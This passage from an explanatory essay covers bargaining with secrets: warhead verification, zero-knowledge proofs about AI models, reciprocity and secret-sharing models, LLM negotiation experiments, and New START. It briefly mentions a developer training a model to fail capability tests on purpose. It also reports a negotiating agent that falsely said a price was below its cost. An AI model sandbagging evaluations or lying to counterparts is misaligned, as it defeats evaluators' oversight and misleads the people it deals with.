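A more basic difficulty is that a country could commit to brigades that don't exist, and the arithmetic would still work. Country 1 cannot check one of the two sites at random, as Bob checks buckets, because the number at either site would reveal the weak point. An inspector trusted by both countries could visit both sites and sign the commitments, but that inspector could simply announce the total instead. Without such an inspector, the countries need a way to measure a secret object that neither side can rig and that doesn't reveal the secret. Physicists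 have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mainly verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers, not warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Negotiators assumed that missiles and bombers were a good guide to a country's striking power, and nobody could easily verify a warhead without exposing its design. Details such as a warhead's explosive power relative to its weight could help another country build its own. But a host that shows inspectors nothing could dismantle a fake and keep the real warhead.

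One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead in full but shows inspectors only a green or red light. As Glaser and colleagues explain, the host must be sure the device leaks nothing, while the inspectors must be sure the host hasn't rigged the light. Both are hard to check in modern electronics.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret. The method compares each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. A beam of fast neutrons passes through each one and strikes an array of detectors behind it. The detectors need no electronics because they contain a gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

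Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles to make up for the neutrons that the warhead will block. If the host expects 1,500 bubbles at some point behind a genuine warhead and the agreed total is 5,000, it loads that detector with 3,500. After the measurement, every detector should show about 5,000, the count with no warhead in the way. If the preloaded number varies randomly too, the random variation also reveals nothing, because it is about 71 bubbles whether the detector started with 3,500 or 1,000.

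The preloads work like Alice's buckets. A host with a fake warhead could prepare an array to match it, so the inspectors randomly choose which array goes with which object. If they put the fake's array behind the real warhead, the counts will be wrong. In a talk with the same title as the *Nature* paper, Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspectors' confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The chance that a cheating host guesses right five times in a row is one in 32. In their simulations, the method detected the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from a test object.

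John Finney of University College London, an outside commentator quoted in Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, pointed out that a host who alters the preloads may leak its own secrets, because the counts no longer cancel out. The method therefore protects only an honest host, which gives hosts another reason not to cheat.

### From simulation to experiment

In 2016, researchers tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They arranged the cubes in a pattern under a cover and placed seven bubble detectors behind it. If the hidden pattern matched the reference, they expected each detector to record a total of roughly 1,190 bubbles over ten exposures of about four minutes each.

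When the patterns matched, the counts varied no more than chance would predict. The researchers also tested four fakes. For three, the probability of getting such large differences by chance was below one in a quadrillion. In the fourth, they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, and the probability was 1.3%. An inspector who rejected only results with a probability below 1% would have accepted this fake. The researchers suggested stricter limits or repeated tests for such cases.

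They also calculated how often a host with one real warhead and nine fakes could cheat undetected. The host's best plan is to prepare one array for the real warhead and nine for the fakes. One time in ten, the inspectors put the right array behind the real warhead, and everything matches. If the test also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. A second independent round would reduce this to about 4%.

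The experiment used one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) credits it with the highest level of information security, but notes that fast neutrons cannot fully distinguish isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain.

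Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam to hide how much of each isotope the object contains. The filter stays in place while the inspectors measure first the reference and then the test object. They can see whether the two results match but not how much of the absorption comes from the filter. In a test with molybdenum and tungsten standing in for two isotopes of plutonium, five-minute measurements easily exposed objects with the wrong mixture. A box made to imitate a cylinder passed when measured head-on but failed when turned. The host has to change the filter for each angle, since several measurements through the same filter could reveal the object's shape.

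The method works best on a plutonium core already removed from the warhead, because the surrounding explosive would otherwise block most of these neutrons. It also needs a detector that measures each neutron's energy, which brings back the problem of untrustworthy electronics.

Kowitt and colleagues addressed that problem with a circuit that has no digital parts. Its roughly 500 ordinary components are all large enough to X-ray or take apart. The circuit counts neutrons in just two energy ranges, one that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one that it doesn't. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six times the statistical uncertainty. Raw signals that might reveal secrets pass through only 15 of the components.

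This result comes from the two days on which the neutron source was stable, and the researchers have not yet tested objects with the wrong shape. They acknowledge that somebody could tamper with the components before delivery. As a safeguard, they suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the instrument and the host take apart all but two. With ten copies, they put the chance of undetected tampering at one in 45. But this assumes that the inspectors would have to rig both of the remaining copies. If one rigged copy were enough to leak the secret, it would escape being taken apart one time in five. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) instead build the protection against tampering into the detector material.

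### Why a match is not enough

A match proves only that two objects are alike. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review of the 2014 protocol by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that the declared warheads would all match one another if they were all empty containers. Inspectors therefore need at least one genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps taken from a missile they pick at random, and they have to guard it between inspections.

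Mistakes can also expose an honest host's secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the preloads, which are a negative image of the warhead. A slight misalignment would outline the edges of its parts, and small errors could add up over many inspections. Glaser and Goldston propose letting the host look at the detectors first. Before it does, somebody photographs the detectors and leaves the film undeveloped. The film acts as a commitment, fixing the data before anyone can read them so that the host cannot alter them undetected. If the host finds nothing secret in the results, it releases the detectors, and the inspectors compare them with the photographs. But a host that can withhold results that reveal secrets can also conceal a failed test, so the inspectors would have to treat a refusal with suspicion.

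Marleau and colleagues also note that one advantage of zero-knowledge proofs becomes a drawback in arms control. Because Bob could have invented the record of his exchange with Alice, he cannot use it to convince anyone else. This would suit a manufacturer that wanted to prove its sales to one rival but not to the rest of the industry. But countries that sign a treaty usually want their allies and the public to believe the results too.

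None of these tests can show that a country has no other warheads hidden elsewhere. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for tracking warheads and exchanging encrypted data about them, to supplement physical inspections. The technology is untried in practice. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon, and New START, which limited American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

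### Proofs about AI models

AI is a promising use for zero-knowledge proofs because the data and the thing they describe can be the same. A commitment to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) fixes the model itself. The owner can then prove something about what the model does without having to work out which weights are safe to show, even if the model's secrets are spread across them.

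*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a company publishes a commitment to its model's weights and then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists two other kinds of proof. One certifies that the company carried out each step of training as it claimed. The other certifies a single property of the finished model, such as its performance on inputs an auditor has chosen.

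The last kind comes closest to proving strength. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), participants proved that a model's error on their own private data was below a set limit, without revealing the exact error. The experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits or physical activities. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models with up to 13 billion weights. It proves that a model the prover has committed to reaches a claimed score on a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

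Most speed measurements concern proofs of a model's output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system called zkLLM, and *DiFR* (2025) collected figures from other work. The researchers used different hardware and covered different parts of the computation, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| What the proof shows | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
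|---|---|---|
| The model produced one token, with a general-purpose system (*DiFR*) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
| The model ran correctly once, with zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| The model ran correctly once, with zkLLM (*DiFR*) | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit |
| The model reaches a claimed score on 512 tokens (*zkLLMPoT*) | 125 million | 15.7 seconds |
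| The same | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. For the model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM's verifier took 2.4 seconds, but producing the proof took 803 seconds per token. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. Newer systems avoid some of this work by proving a whole answer at once, and *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by network layer so that many computers can work on it in parallel.

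Proving a score takes less time because the model reads the whole text in one pass. At 131 seconds per text, a test with 1,000 texts would take a day and a half, which is slow but acceptable if two parties are negotiating over something important. The largest model had 104 times as many weights as the smallest, but its proof took only about eight times as long.

The most capable models are far larger than this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI systems in use, says the method still needs research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered it. A version that already exists for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, produces proofs that stay the same size however large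 the model is, though a short proof can still take a long time to produce.

Some faster methods give up secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a protocol that takes milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights. That may suit a customer who only wants to know whether a company ran the right model, but a bargainer would give away part of its secret with every proof.

Secure hardware is a more practical alternative for large models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would run an evaluator's test on a developer's model and reveal only the result, so the evaluator would not see the weights and the developer would not see the test. Researchers have built a prototype with existing hardware. As with the sealed negotiations described earlier, both sides would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

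Even a fast and perfect proof would certify only how the model did on a particular test. The developer could have trained the model on the questions, so the developer should commit to a model before the evaluator chooses them, just as Alice fills her buckets before Bob chooses. This works for a claim of strength, because a model can't solve hard new problems unless it has the ability. A claim of weakness, such as that a model can't break into computer systems, is harder to prove, because the developer might have trained the model to fail such tests on purpose.

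Promises about behaviour are harder still to verify, because no test covers every situation the model might meet. For a short program like those in the open-source games, a proof could show that it would disclose its secret to a particular partner, even if its code stayed private. With a large model, a bargainer could instead demand proof that each offer came from the model the other side had committed to, which would stop the other side from secretly switching to a more aggressive model between offers. But these proofs would cover only the offers, so Country 1 could attach a valid proof to each one and still send its army to the weak point if it learned the location some other way.

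## Can reciprocity work when neither side can bind itself?

A cryptographic proof can show that a bargainer's figures are true, but it cannot make the other side disclose anything in return. Bargainers without a court, a deposit or another commitment device can still disclose a little at a time and stop if the other side stops. They then have to rely on the threat of stopping, instead of a binding promise, to keep each other disclosing.

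### Secrets in instalments

Suppose the small manufacturer and its rival take turns revealing facts about their businesses. Each disclosure lowers the revealing firm's payoff by 0.6 and raises the other firm's by 1. After each disclosure, the talks continue with probability *p*, and otherwise they end for some outside reason. If either firm stays silent on its turn, the other never discloses anything again.

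A firm that stops gets nothing more. A firm that discloses pays a cost *l* and, with probability *p*, receives a fact worth *g* in reply. If the talks then continue, it faces the same choice again. The value *V* of going on is therefore

*V* = −*l* + *p*(*g* + *pV*), which gives *V* = (*pg* − *l*)/(1 − *p*²).

Continuing is worthwhile if *pg* is at least *l*, which with these numbers means *p* must be at least 0.6. If *p* is 0.9, a firm whose turn it is can expect to gain about 1.58 by continuing. If *p* is 0.5, its expected loss is about 0.13, so neither firm starts. Mutual silence is an equilibrium whatever *p* is, because nobody gains by disclosing to a firm that will never reply.

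The exchange fails if both firms know when it will end. Suppose they agree on ten disclosures. The firm that owes the tenth gets nothing for it, so it saves 0.6 by staying silent. The other firm expects this and withholds the ninth, which removes the reason for the eighth, and so on back to the first. If the exchange ends at random instead, every disclosure might still bring a reply.

Disclosing information in small instalments limits how much a firm can lose to a cheat. If the manufacturer reveals a tenth of its information at a time, the rival can take only a tenth before the manufacturer notices the cheating.

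Some secrets fail the test no matter how likely the talks are to continue. In the example of the two countries on the verge of war, a successful strike on the weak point lowers country 2's payoff by 0.3 and raises country 1's by only 0.1. Two countries that traded such secrets and then used them would each lose more than they gained. Reciprocity of this kind supports only disclosures that help the recipient more than they hurt the discloser. The location of a weak point also can't be disclosed in instalments, and the country that learns it may be able to end the relationship by using it.

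### When each idea builds on the last

The threat to stop sharing is also weak if a firm can hand over plausible but worthless information and the other firm discovers this only after the talks. Until then, the other firm keeps sharing genuine information, so the dishonest firm loses nothing by lying.

Honest exchange can survive if each new idea builds on the one before. For example, engineers from two competing firms might trade ideas for improving the same manufacturing process. If one engineer gives the other a false idea, the other cannot work out the next genuine one, so the liar gets nothing useful back.

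Whether this is enough depends on how closely the firms compete. Suppose a fraction *θ* of each firm's customers could also buy from the other. On those customers, a firm profits only from a cost advantage over its competitor, while on the rest it keeps everything it saves. Each new idea saves *b* times as much as the previous one, and whoever hears an idea has a probability *p* of thinking of the next. A firm that keeps its latest idea, which saves *d*, earns an extra *θd* from the customers the firms share. A firm that passes the idea on gives up this advantage but can expect further savings on its other customers worth

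(1 − *θ*)*d*(*pb* + *p*²*b*² + …) = (1 − *θ*)*d* × *pb*/(1 − *pb*).

Passing an idea on is at least as good as keeping it when *pb* ≥ *θ*. If *p* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, the engineers keep talking if the firms have no more than 54% of their customers in common. Neither firm withholds anything during the conversation, which ends when one of them runs out of ideas.

Starting a conversation with a newcomer is harder, because the firm has to share everything it has learned to get one new idea back. With the same numbers and a newcomer that shares 10% of the firm's customers, a firm with seven ideas would start talking, but a firm with eight would not. The most developed ideas therefore tend to stay with the few firms that produced them.

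### Finding out whether a partner is worth the risk

In other exchanges, two parties want to work together, but neither knows whether the other has anything to offer. *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns* (Dziuda and Gradwohl, 2015) models two parties who must show each other evidence before they can carry out a joint project. They might be firms with complementary expertise, or criminals who each fear that the other is an undercover police officer.

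A party is *viable* if its evidence is sound. An unviable party cannot forge good evidence, and its flaw becomes visible once it has disclosed a certain amount. Each party receives *v* from the project, but only if both are viable and both disclose everything. A viable party that reveals its evidence to an unviable one loses its privacy and gets no project.

A known last round does not undermine the exchange here, because the party that discloses last gets the project in return. Dziuda and Gradwohl show that viable partners can exchange everything in equilibrium if *pv* is at least the cost of complete disclosure, where *p* is the probability that a partner is viable. If either side departs from the agreed sequence, the other treats it as unviable and discloses nothing more of value.

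The remaining harm comes from evidence that viable parties reveal to unviable ones. Suppose complete disclosure does 1 unit of harm, revealing the first half of the evidence does only a quarter of that, and an unviable party's flaw is equally likely to appear at any point in its evidence.

If the first party reveals everything at once, it loses 1 whenever the second party is unviable. The second party loses nothing, because it sees all the evidence before replying.

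They can do better in three rounds. The first party reveals half, the second reveals everything, and the first reveals the rest. If the second party is unviable, it learns only half of the first party's evidence before its flaw appears, so the first party loses 0.25. If the first party is unviable, its opening half exposes the flaw half the time, and the second party then reveals nothing. The rest of the time, the second party reveals everything, so the second party loses 0.5 on average, and the total loss falls to 0.75.

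Finer steps help further. If the harm is proportional to the amount disclosed raised to a power *α* greater than 1, Dziuda and Gradwohl's result implies that the total approaches 2/(*α* + 1) as the steps get smaller. In this example *α* is 2, so the limit is about 0.67. But the same calculation shows that small steps can also make things worse:

| Share of the harm done by the first half | All at once | Three rounds | Many small steps |
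|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 71% | 1 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

In the last row, the dangerous facts come early, so taking turns exposes both parties to serious harm before either has learned much about the other. It is then better for one party to take the whole risk. If the parties can choose the order, they should begin with evidence that is hard for an unviable party to produce but does little damage if it leaks. The manufacturer might start with audited totals and disclose its supplier's name last.

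An impostor, such as a firm with nothing to contribute to a merger, may still have secrets, such as accounts it doesn't want a competitor to see. Dziuda and Gradwohl show that when impostors have secrets, disclosing everything at once is never the best plan for viable parties. Suppose the first party must reveal a large part of its evidence, and the second answers with only a small piece before the first reveals the rest. If the first party is an impostor, it would give away too much for too little, so it drops out at once. If the second party is an impostor, it can likewise lose more by revealing its small piece than it would gain from the rest of the first party's evidence.

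The model leaves out an important part of bargaining, which is using the other side's secret to demand a larger share. It fixes the project's value to each side in advance, so a party that learns the other's secret can misuse it only if the project falls through.

### Selling proof a little at a time

Payment can replace reciprocal disclosure when only one side has a secret. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) study an agent who can prove to a firm that she is competent. Once the firm has seen the proof, it has no reason to pay for it, which is Arrow's problem again. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that she can do best by giving away some of the proof and then selling the rest in small pieces.

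Suppose, for example, that hiring a competent consultant would earn the firm 1 and hiring an incompetent one would lose it 1. The firm thinks the two are equally likely, so hiring without proof is worth nothing on average. It would pay 0.5 in advance for a complete proof, because half the time it would find a consultant who earns it 1.

The consultant could instead begin with a test that all competent consultants and about 41% of incompetent ones pass. The firm would pay up to 0.29 for this test. If she passed, it would pay another 0.29 for a complete proof, so a competent consultant would earn 0.59 in total. With more and finer tests, her earnings approach 0.69. The firm pays each time because the tests would otherwise stop. She takes each test because she loses nothing by it and the next payment depends on it. At the final test she is indifferent between taking it and refusing, so the exchange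 need not unravel from the last round backward.

A competent consultant still earns less than 1, her value to the firm, because incompetent consultants collect some of the firm's money before a test exposes them. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that, in general, the seller can keep only part of the value of her information unless a third party helps, and then she can capture all of it.

The example also explains the free sample. If the firm initially thought that only 20% of consultants were competent, it would pay nothing for a test that raised its estimate to 50%, because hiring would still not be profitable on average. A competent consultant should take that test for free and then charge for the rest, earning up to 0.69. If she sold a complete proof at the start, the firm would pay only 0.2.

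The buyer in this example doesn't compete with the seller. If the manufacturer sold information to its rival, it would also have to charge for the business it would lose. For a class of games with two actions and two possible states of the world, *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (2025) finds that competing firms will share information only if they are paid. As competition grows fiercer, it can be best to sell nothing.

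### A last round that nobody can recognise

Cryptographers ran into the problem of the known last round when they stopped assuming that people are either honest or malicious. In *secret sharing*, a trusted issuer splits a secret into pieces, as the three firms described earlier did with their sales figures, and gives one piece to each member of a group. The members can recover the secret only if enough of them combine their pieces.

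Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked whether self-interested people would pool their pieces of a secret. They assumed that everyone wants to learn the secret and also prefers that as few others as possible learn it. If three people need all three pieces and announce them at the same moment, one person's silence does not affect what the other two send. That person learns just as much by staying silent, while the others may learn nothing. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody sends anything.

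Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows the maximum number of rounds. Halpern and Teague prove this by working backwards from the last possible message, much as in the ten-disclosure example. Their result also covers protocols for exchanging secrets fairly, and every such protocol they found had a known maximum.

One solution is to make it unpredictable which round will reveal the secret. In a simplified version, the issuer hands out new pieces in every round. With probability *β* the pieces combine into the real secret, and otherwise they form a recognisable blank, but nobody can tell which until the pieces are combined. If anyone withholds a piece, the others stop for good.

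Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 1, learning it alone is worth 1.5, and never learning it is worth 0. Someone who withholds a piece gets 1.5 if the round is real and 0 if it isn't, or 1.5*β* on average. Someone who keeps cooperating eventually gets 1, so cooperating is at least as good if *β* is at most two-thirds. If learning the secret alone were worth 10, *β* could be at most 0.1, and the group would still learn the secret but would need at least ten rounds on average.

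Halpern and Teague's own method leaves the timing of disclosure to the participants. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) describes a version for three people in which each attempt takes four rounds of messages, and the secret comes out only if all three participants' random bits are 1. The number of attempts has no fixed limit, but its average is finite.

This method needs everyone to send messages at the same time. Halpern and Teague doubted that anything similar could work when messages can arrive at any time. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) supports their doubt for games that stop as soon as one participant learns the secret. It proves that no protocol without synchronised messages can lead to this result in finite time if following it must be rational at every stage.

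The issuer also certifies the pieces, so nobody can substitute a false one, but bargainers with separate secrets can still lie about them. Suppose two firms want to learn only whether their answers to a yes-or-no question match. A firm that enters the opposite of its true answer can reverse the result, which misleads its partner while the firm itself still learns the truth. Random timing doesn't prevent such lies or misuse of the secret afterwards. It works only for parties who would rather both know the secret than both remain ignorant, and two countries with weaknesses to hide may prefer to remain ignorant.

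### What bargainers do with more information

These models assume that people work out the best response to every disclosure. Experiments show what bargainers actually do, but most give participants information instead of letting them decide whether to reveal it.

In 1982 the economists Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs of people divide lottery tickets. One player could win $20 and the other only $5, and the experimenters varied who knew both prizes. When the player with the $5 prize knew only their own prize, the pairs tended to divide the tickets about equally. When that player knew both prizes, that player often demanded more tickets to make up for the smaller prize. The results therefore depended mostly on which player had the information, not just on how much the pair had between them. In a 1999 paper, Murnighan and colleagues called the choice of whether to reveal information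 the information dilemma, because negotiators who reveal what they want may find better deals but also become easier to exploit.

This dilemma now arises when language models bargain for their users. In December 2025, about seventy people let agents based on Anthropic's Claude buy and sell goods for them, and the agents closed 186 deals. Such an agent may need both the price its user hopes to pay, say $500, and the most the user would pay, say $1,000. A seller who learned the higher figure could demand it.

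Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten recent language models in this position. In their simplest game, a seller and a buyer bargained over one item. Each knew its own cost or value, and both knew that these were drawn from a range of 20 to 100. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 30 times under each set of conditions. The researchers used 15 pairs of costs and values for which a sale would benefit both sides, and ran each pair twice, once with each side starting. The agents could exchange two, four or six messages.

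Some agents received no information about the other side, some learned only that a profitable price existed, and some learned the other side's exact cost or value. Each agreement scored 1 if it divided the gains equally and 0 if one side took everything.

When agents knew each other's exact figures, they often reached more deals but split the gains less evenly. With four messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed in 70% of negotiations when the agents knew only that a deal was possible, and in 93.3% when they knew the exact figures. But the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, the score for a 94–6 split. With six messages, agreement for xAI's Grok 4.7 rose from 80% to 100%, while its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

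The agent that could make the last offer usually took most of the gains. With only two messages, one side proposed a price and the other could only accept or refuse it. When GPT-5.1 sellers proposed the price, they took 68.8% of the gains if they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97.3% if they knew the buyer's exact value. When the buyer proposed, exact information cut the seller's share from 27.4% to 0.4%. The agents behaved much like the seller in the pricing example, who charges a buyer whatever the buyer has proved they would pay.

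Allowing more messages protected many of the weaker parties. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents had exact information, the average score of their agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. With six messages, and counting failed talks as 0, exact information improved overall results for seven of the ten models and worsened them for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

Vague information often worked better than exact values in two more complicated games. In the first, two agents traded several units of two goods. Knowing how the other agent ranked the goods was usually enough to find a valuable trade, and exact values mainly helped agents demand more for themselves. GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the possible gains with rankings alone and 90.8% with exact values. In markets where the second agent had more room to take advantage of the first, exact values raised the second agent's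 gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did better with exact values, achieving 85.6% of the possible gains, compared with 72.1% with rankings alone. With ten goods to trade, exact values helped almost every model, because good trades were harder to find.

The second game was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each named a price once. Knowing everyone's exact values made sellers ask for more and most buyers offer less, so many sales that would have benefited both sides didn't happen. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others' values ranked, and 64.1% when they knew the exact values.

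Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, another copy of the same model, instead of to the two traders. The mediator proposed a trade to maximise total gains, and each side could accept or refuse. The gains came close to the maximum, whereas giving the traders exact information had reduced their gains on the same markets. This fits the case for settlement escrows and sealed negotiations, which use each side's private figures to find a deal without revealing them to the other.

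Keeping everything secret also had disadvantages. In one negotiation, a seller with a cost of 22.4 told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, whose value was 26.6, offered at most 26. The seller refused, although selling at 26 would have gained it 3.6. If the seller had been able to prove only that its cost was below 25, the buyer would have had no reason to believe the false claim.

These results come from small sets of artificial markets, and the confidence intervals do not show how much a model's answers would vary if it replayed the same game. The researchers also supplied the information truthfully and at no cost. Neither they nor Roth and Murnighan let a bargainer make disclosure conditional on the other side first committing to certain terms. The experiments therefore show how bargainers can exploit unconditional disclosure, but not how well a binding condition would prevent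 that exploitation.

### Inspections, data and New START

Arms control is the clearest real case of disclosure between parties that nobody can bind. No international court has an army to enforce a treaty, so if one country breaks it, the others can only retaliate or leave. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that they help an attacker.

A small difference in how much inspections reveal can determine whether an arms agreement is worthwhile. Suppose each of two countries would gain 10 by limiting its weapons. A country that cheated would gain 30 if it wasn't caught and nothing if it was, because the agreement would collapse. Each country would therefore do better by cheating unless inspectors had at least a two-thirds chance of catching it. If inspections that thorough exposed weaknesses that reduced each country's gain by 8, both would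 still gain 2 from the agreement. If the reduction were 12, both would be better off without an agreement. Less thorough inspections wouldn't help, because both countries would then cheat.

The United States and Russia accepted such a trade-off in New START, which entered into force in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Twice a year, they exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. They notified each other of changes in between, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could check a sample of the declarations, so a false one might be caught.

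The two sides disclosed in instalments, but with a known end, since the treaty was to last ten years with a single extension of at most five. If disclosure had only harmed the country that disclosed, the reasoning about a known last round implies that neither side would have disclosed anything from the start. Yet the exchanges continued for more than a decade. One explanation is that disclosure also benefited the discloser, because a country that showed it was within the limits gave the other less reason to build more weapons. Both sides could also hope for another treaty, and satellites already revealed part of what they declared.

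Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian defence sites while helping Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases. Fear of exposure may have been a real motive, or an excuse to put pressure on Washington. Outsiders could not easily tell which, and they had the same difficulty interpreting Iraq's resistance to inspectors.

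In response, the United States withheld its own half-yearly data and, from June 2023, most of the notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It called these steps countermeasures and said it would reverse them if Russia complied again. In theory, such punishment keeps an exchange in instalments going. Here it stopped Russia from receiving data without giving any in return, but it did not persuade Russia to resume compliance. This suggests that Russia valued the American data less than whatever it gained by withholding its own.

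The treaty expired in February 2026 and no longer requires either country to limit its strategic weapons, exchange data or admit inspectors. Each can still watch the other with satellites and other intelligence, but these cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries. Either government could restart an exchange by publishing its total numbers of warheads and launchers, which would reveal little about where to strike. It could then hold back more sensitive data until the other reciprocated.

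## Which kinds of exploitation remain?

Exploitation can take five forms when a bargainer has a secret. The other side may take the secret and give nothing back, use it against the bargainer, impose lopsided terms, or penalise the bargainer for staying silent. The two sides may also make a deal that harms outsiders. A working conditional disclosure protocol protects well against the first form, and it protects a revealed weakness for as long as the other side's promise binds. It offers much less protection against the other three, and the threats that support it can make lopsided terms worse.

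### Taking a secret or using it as a weapon

A conditional device releases its owner's secret only to a matching device, so nobody can collect a secret and withhold their own. Programs that simulate each other leave a small margin for cheating, and firms that exchange messages need a referee or deposits. In both cases, taking a secret without sharing one can still be unprofitable.

The other side may still give back less than it receives. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each device discloses its owner's whole type, so nobody can get a valuable secret in exchange for a trivial one. Real bargainers, however, usually exchange selected facts. The small manufacturer might reveal its supplier's name in return for its rival's estimate of the savings from a merger, then find that the rival had already published the estimate. To avoid this, the manufacturer has to specify which facts it wants and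 who must certify them.

The matching device also commits the recipient to leave a revealed weakness alone. In the model, each country acts only once, so this promise doesn't have to last. In practice, country 1 will still know where country 2's weak point is long after the deal.

### Lopsided terms

The folk theorem guarantees each player only its floor, which can be lower than what it would get without devices. A strong country 2 would get 0.6 without them, but its floor is 0.45 because country 1 can use its device to threaten to offer nothing and strike one of the two possible weak points at random.

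This threat fits the definition of interim individual rationality, which requires a single punishment that works against every type. Country 1 must therefore flip a fair coin to choose which site to strike. If it always struck the first site, a strong country 2 would get 0.3 with its weak point there, but still 0.6 with its weak point at the second site.

The devices can support a peaceful agreement that gives country 2 only 0.45 if it is strong and 0.05 if it is weak. At the other extreme, they can support the flat share of 0.6 described earlier.

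| Arrangement | Strong country 2 gets | Weak country 2 gets | Country 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Peace on the worst terms for country 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Peace on the worst terms for country 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

On the worst terms for country 2, country 1 gains 0.25 on average. Avoiding war accounts for 0.1 of this, and the other 0.15 comes from country 2. The agreement is still ex post efficient, so efficiency does not prevent exploitation. Country 2 cannot escape by declining to use a device, because country 1's device punishes that too. Both types of country 2 would be better off without such devices.

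All of this depends on a threat that country 1 would not want to carry out. War and a blind strike would give it 0.15 against a strong army and 0.55 against a weak one, or 0.35 on average, compared with 0.5 from its usual low offer. The theorem assumes that the device carries out the threat anyway if country 2 defies it, and that country 2 expects this.

Such harsh terms fail if a refusal only returns the countries to ordinary bargaining, as in Celik and Peters's model. Country 1's average under a peaceful agreement must then lie between 0.5 and 0.6, instead of between 0.4 and 0.75, provided it does not take a refusal as a sign of strength. Bargainers who want protection from lopsided terms should therefore limit the threats that can be built into the devices.

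### Penalties for silence

The devices in the folk theorem are designed to punish silence, because the punishment makes each side take part. But they also punish a party that stays silent for an innocent reason, such as having no proof, owing confidentiality to somebody else, or distrusting the hardware. For example, if a treaty with an ally forbids a strong country 2 from admitting inspectors, country 1's threat lowers country 2's average payoff by 0.15.

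A widely used protocol can also hurt people who never agreed to use it. In the earlier example where half the owners had no audited accounts, buyers paid $5.25 million for a firm whose owner disclosed no accounts. If every buyer used a device that blocked any deal without accounts, owners without them could not sell at all.

A protocol can reduce this pressure by hiding who took part, as a settlement escrow does. This is harder when disclosure is visible, as when inspectors visit a base.

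### Deals at other people's expense

The folk theorem covers only the players' payoffs, so an outcome can be efficient for them and still harm everyone else. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 40 units and earns 1,600. If they agree to produce 30 units each, they each earn 1,800. The firms gain 400 in total, but their customers lose 1,400 because they buy less and pay 60 per unit instead of 40. When costs differ and are secret, conditional disclosure makes such a cartel easier to run, because the firms can prove their costs and shift production to the firm with lower costs.

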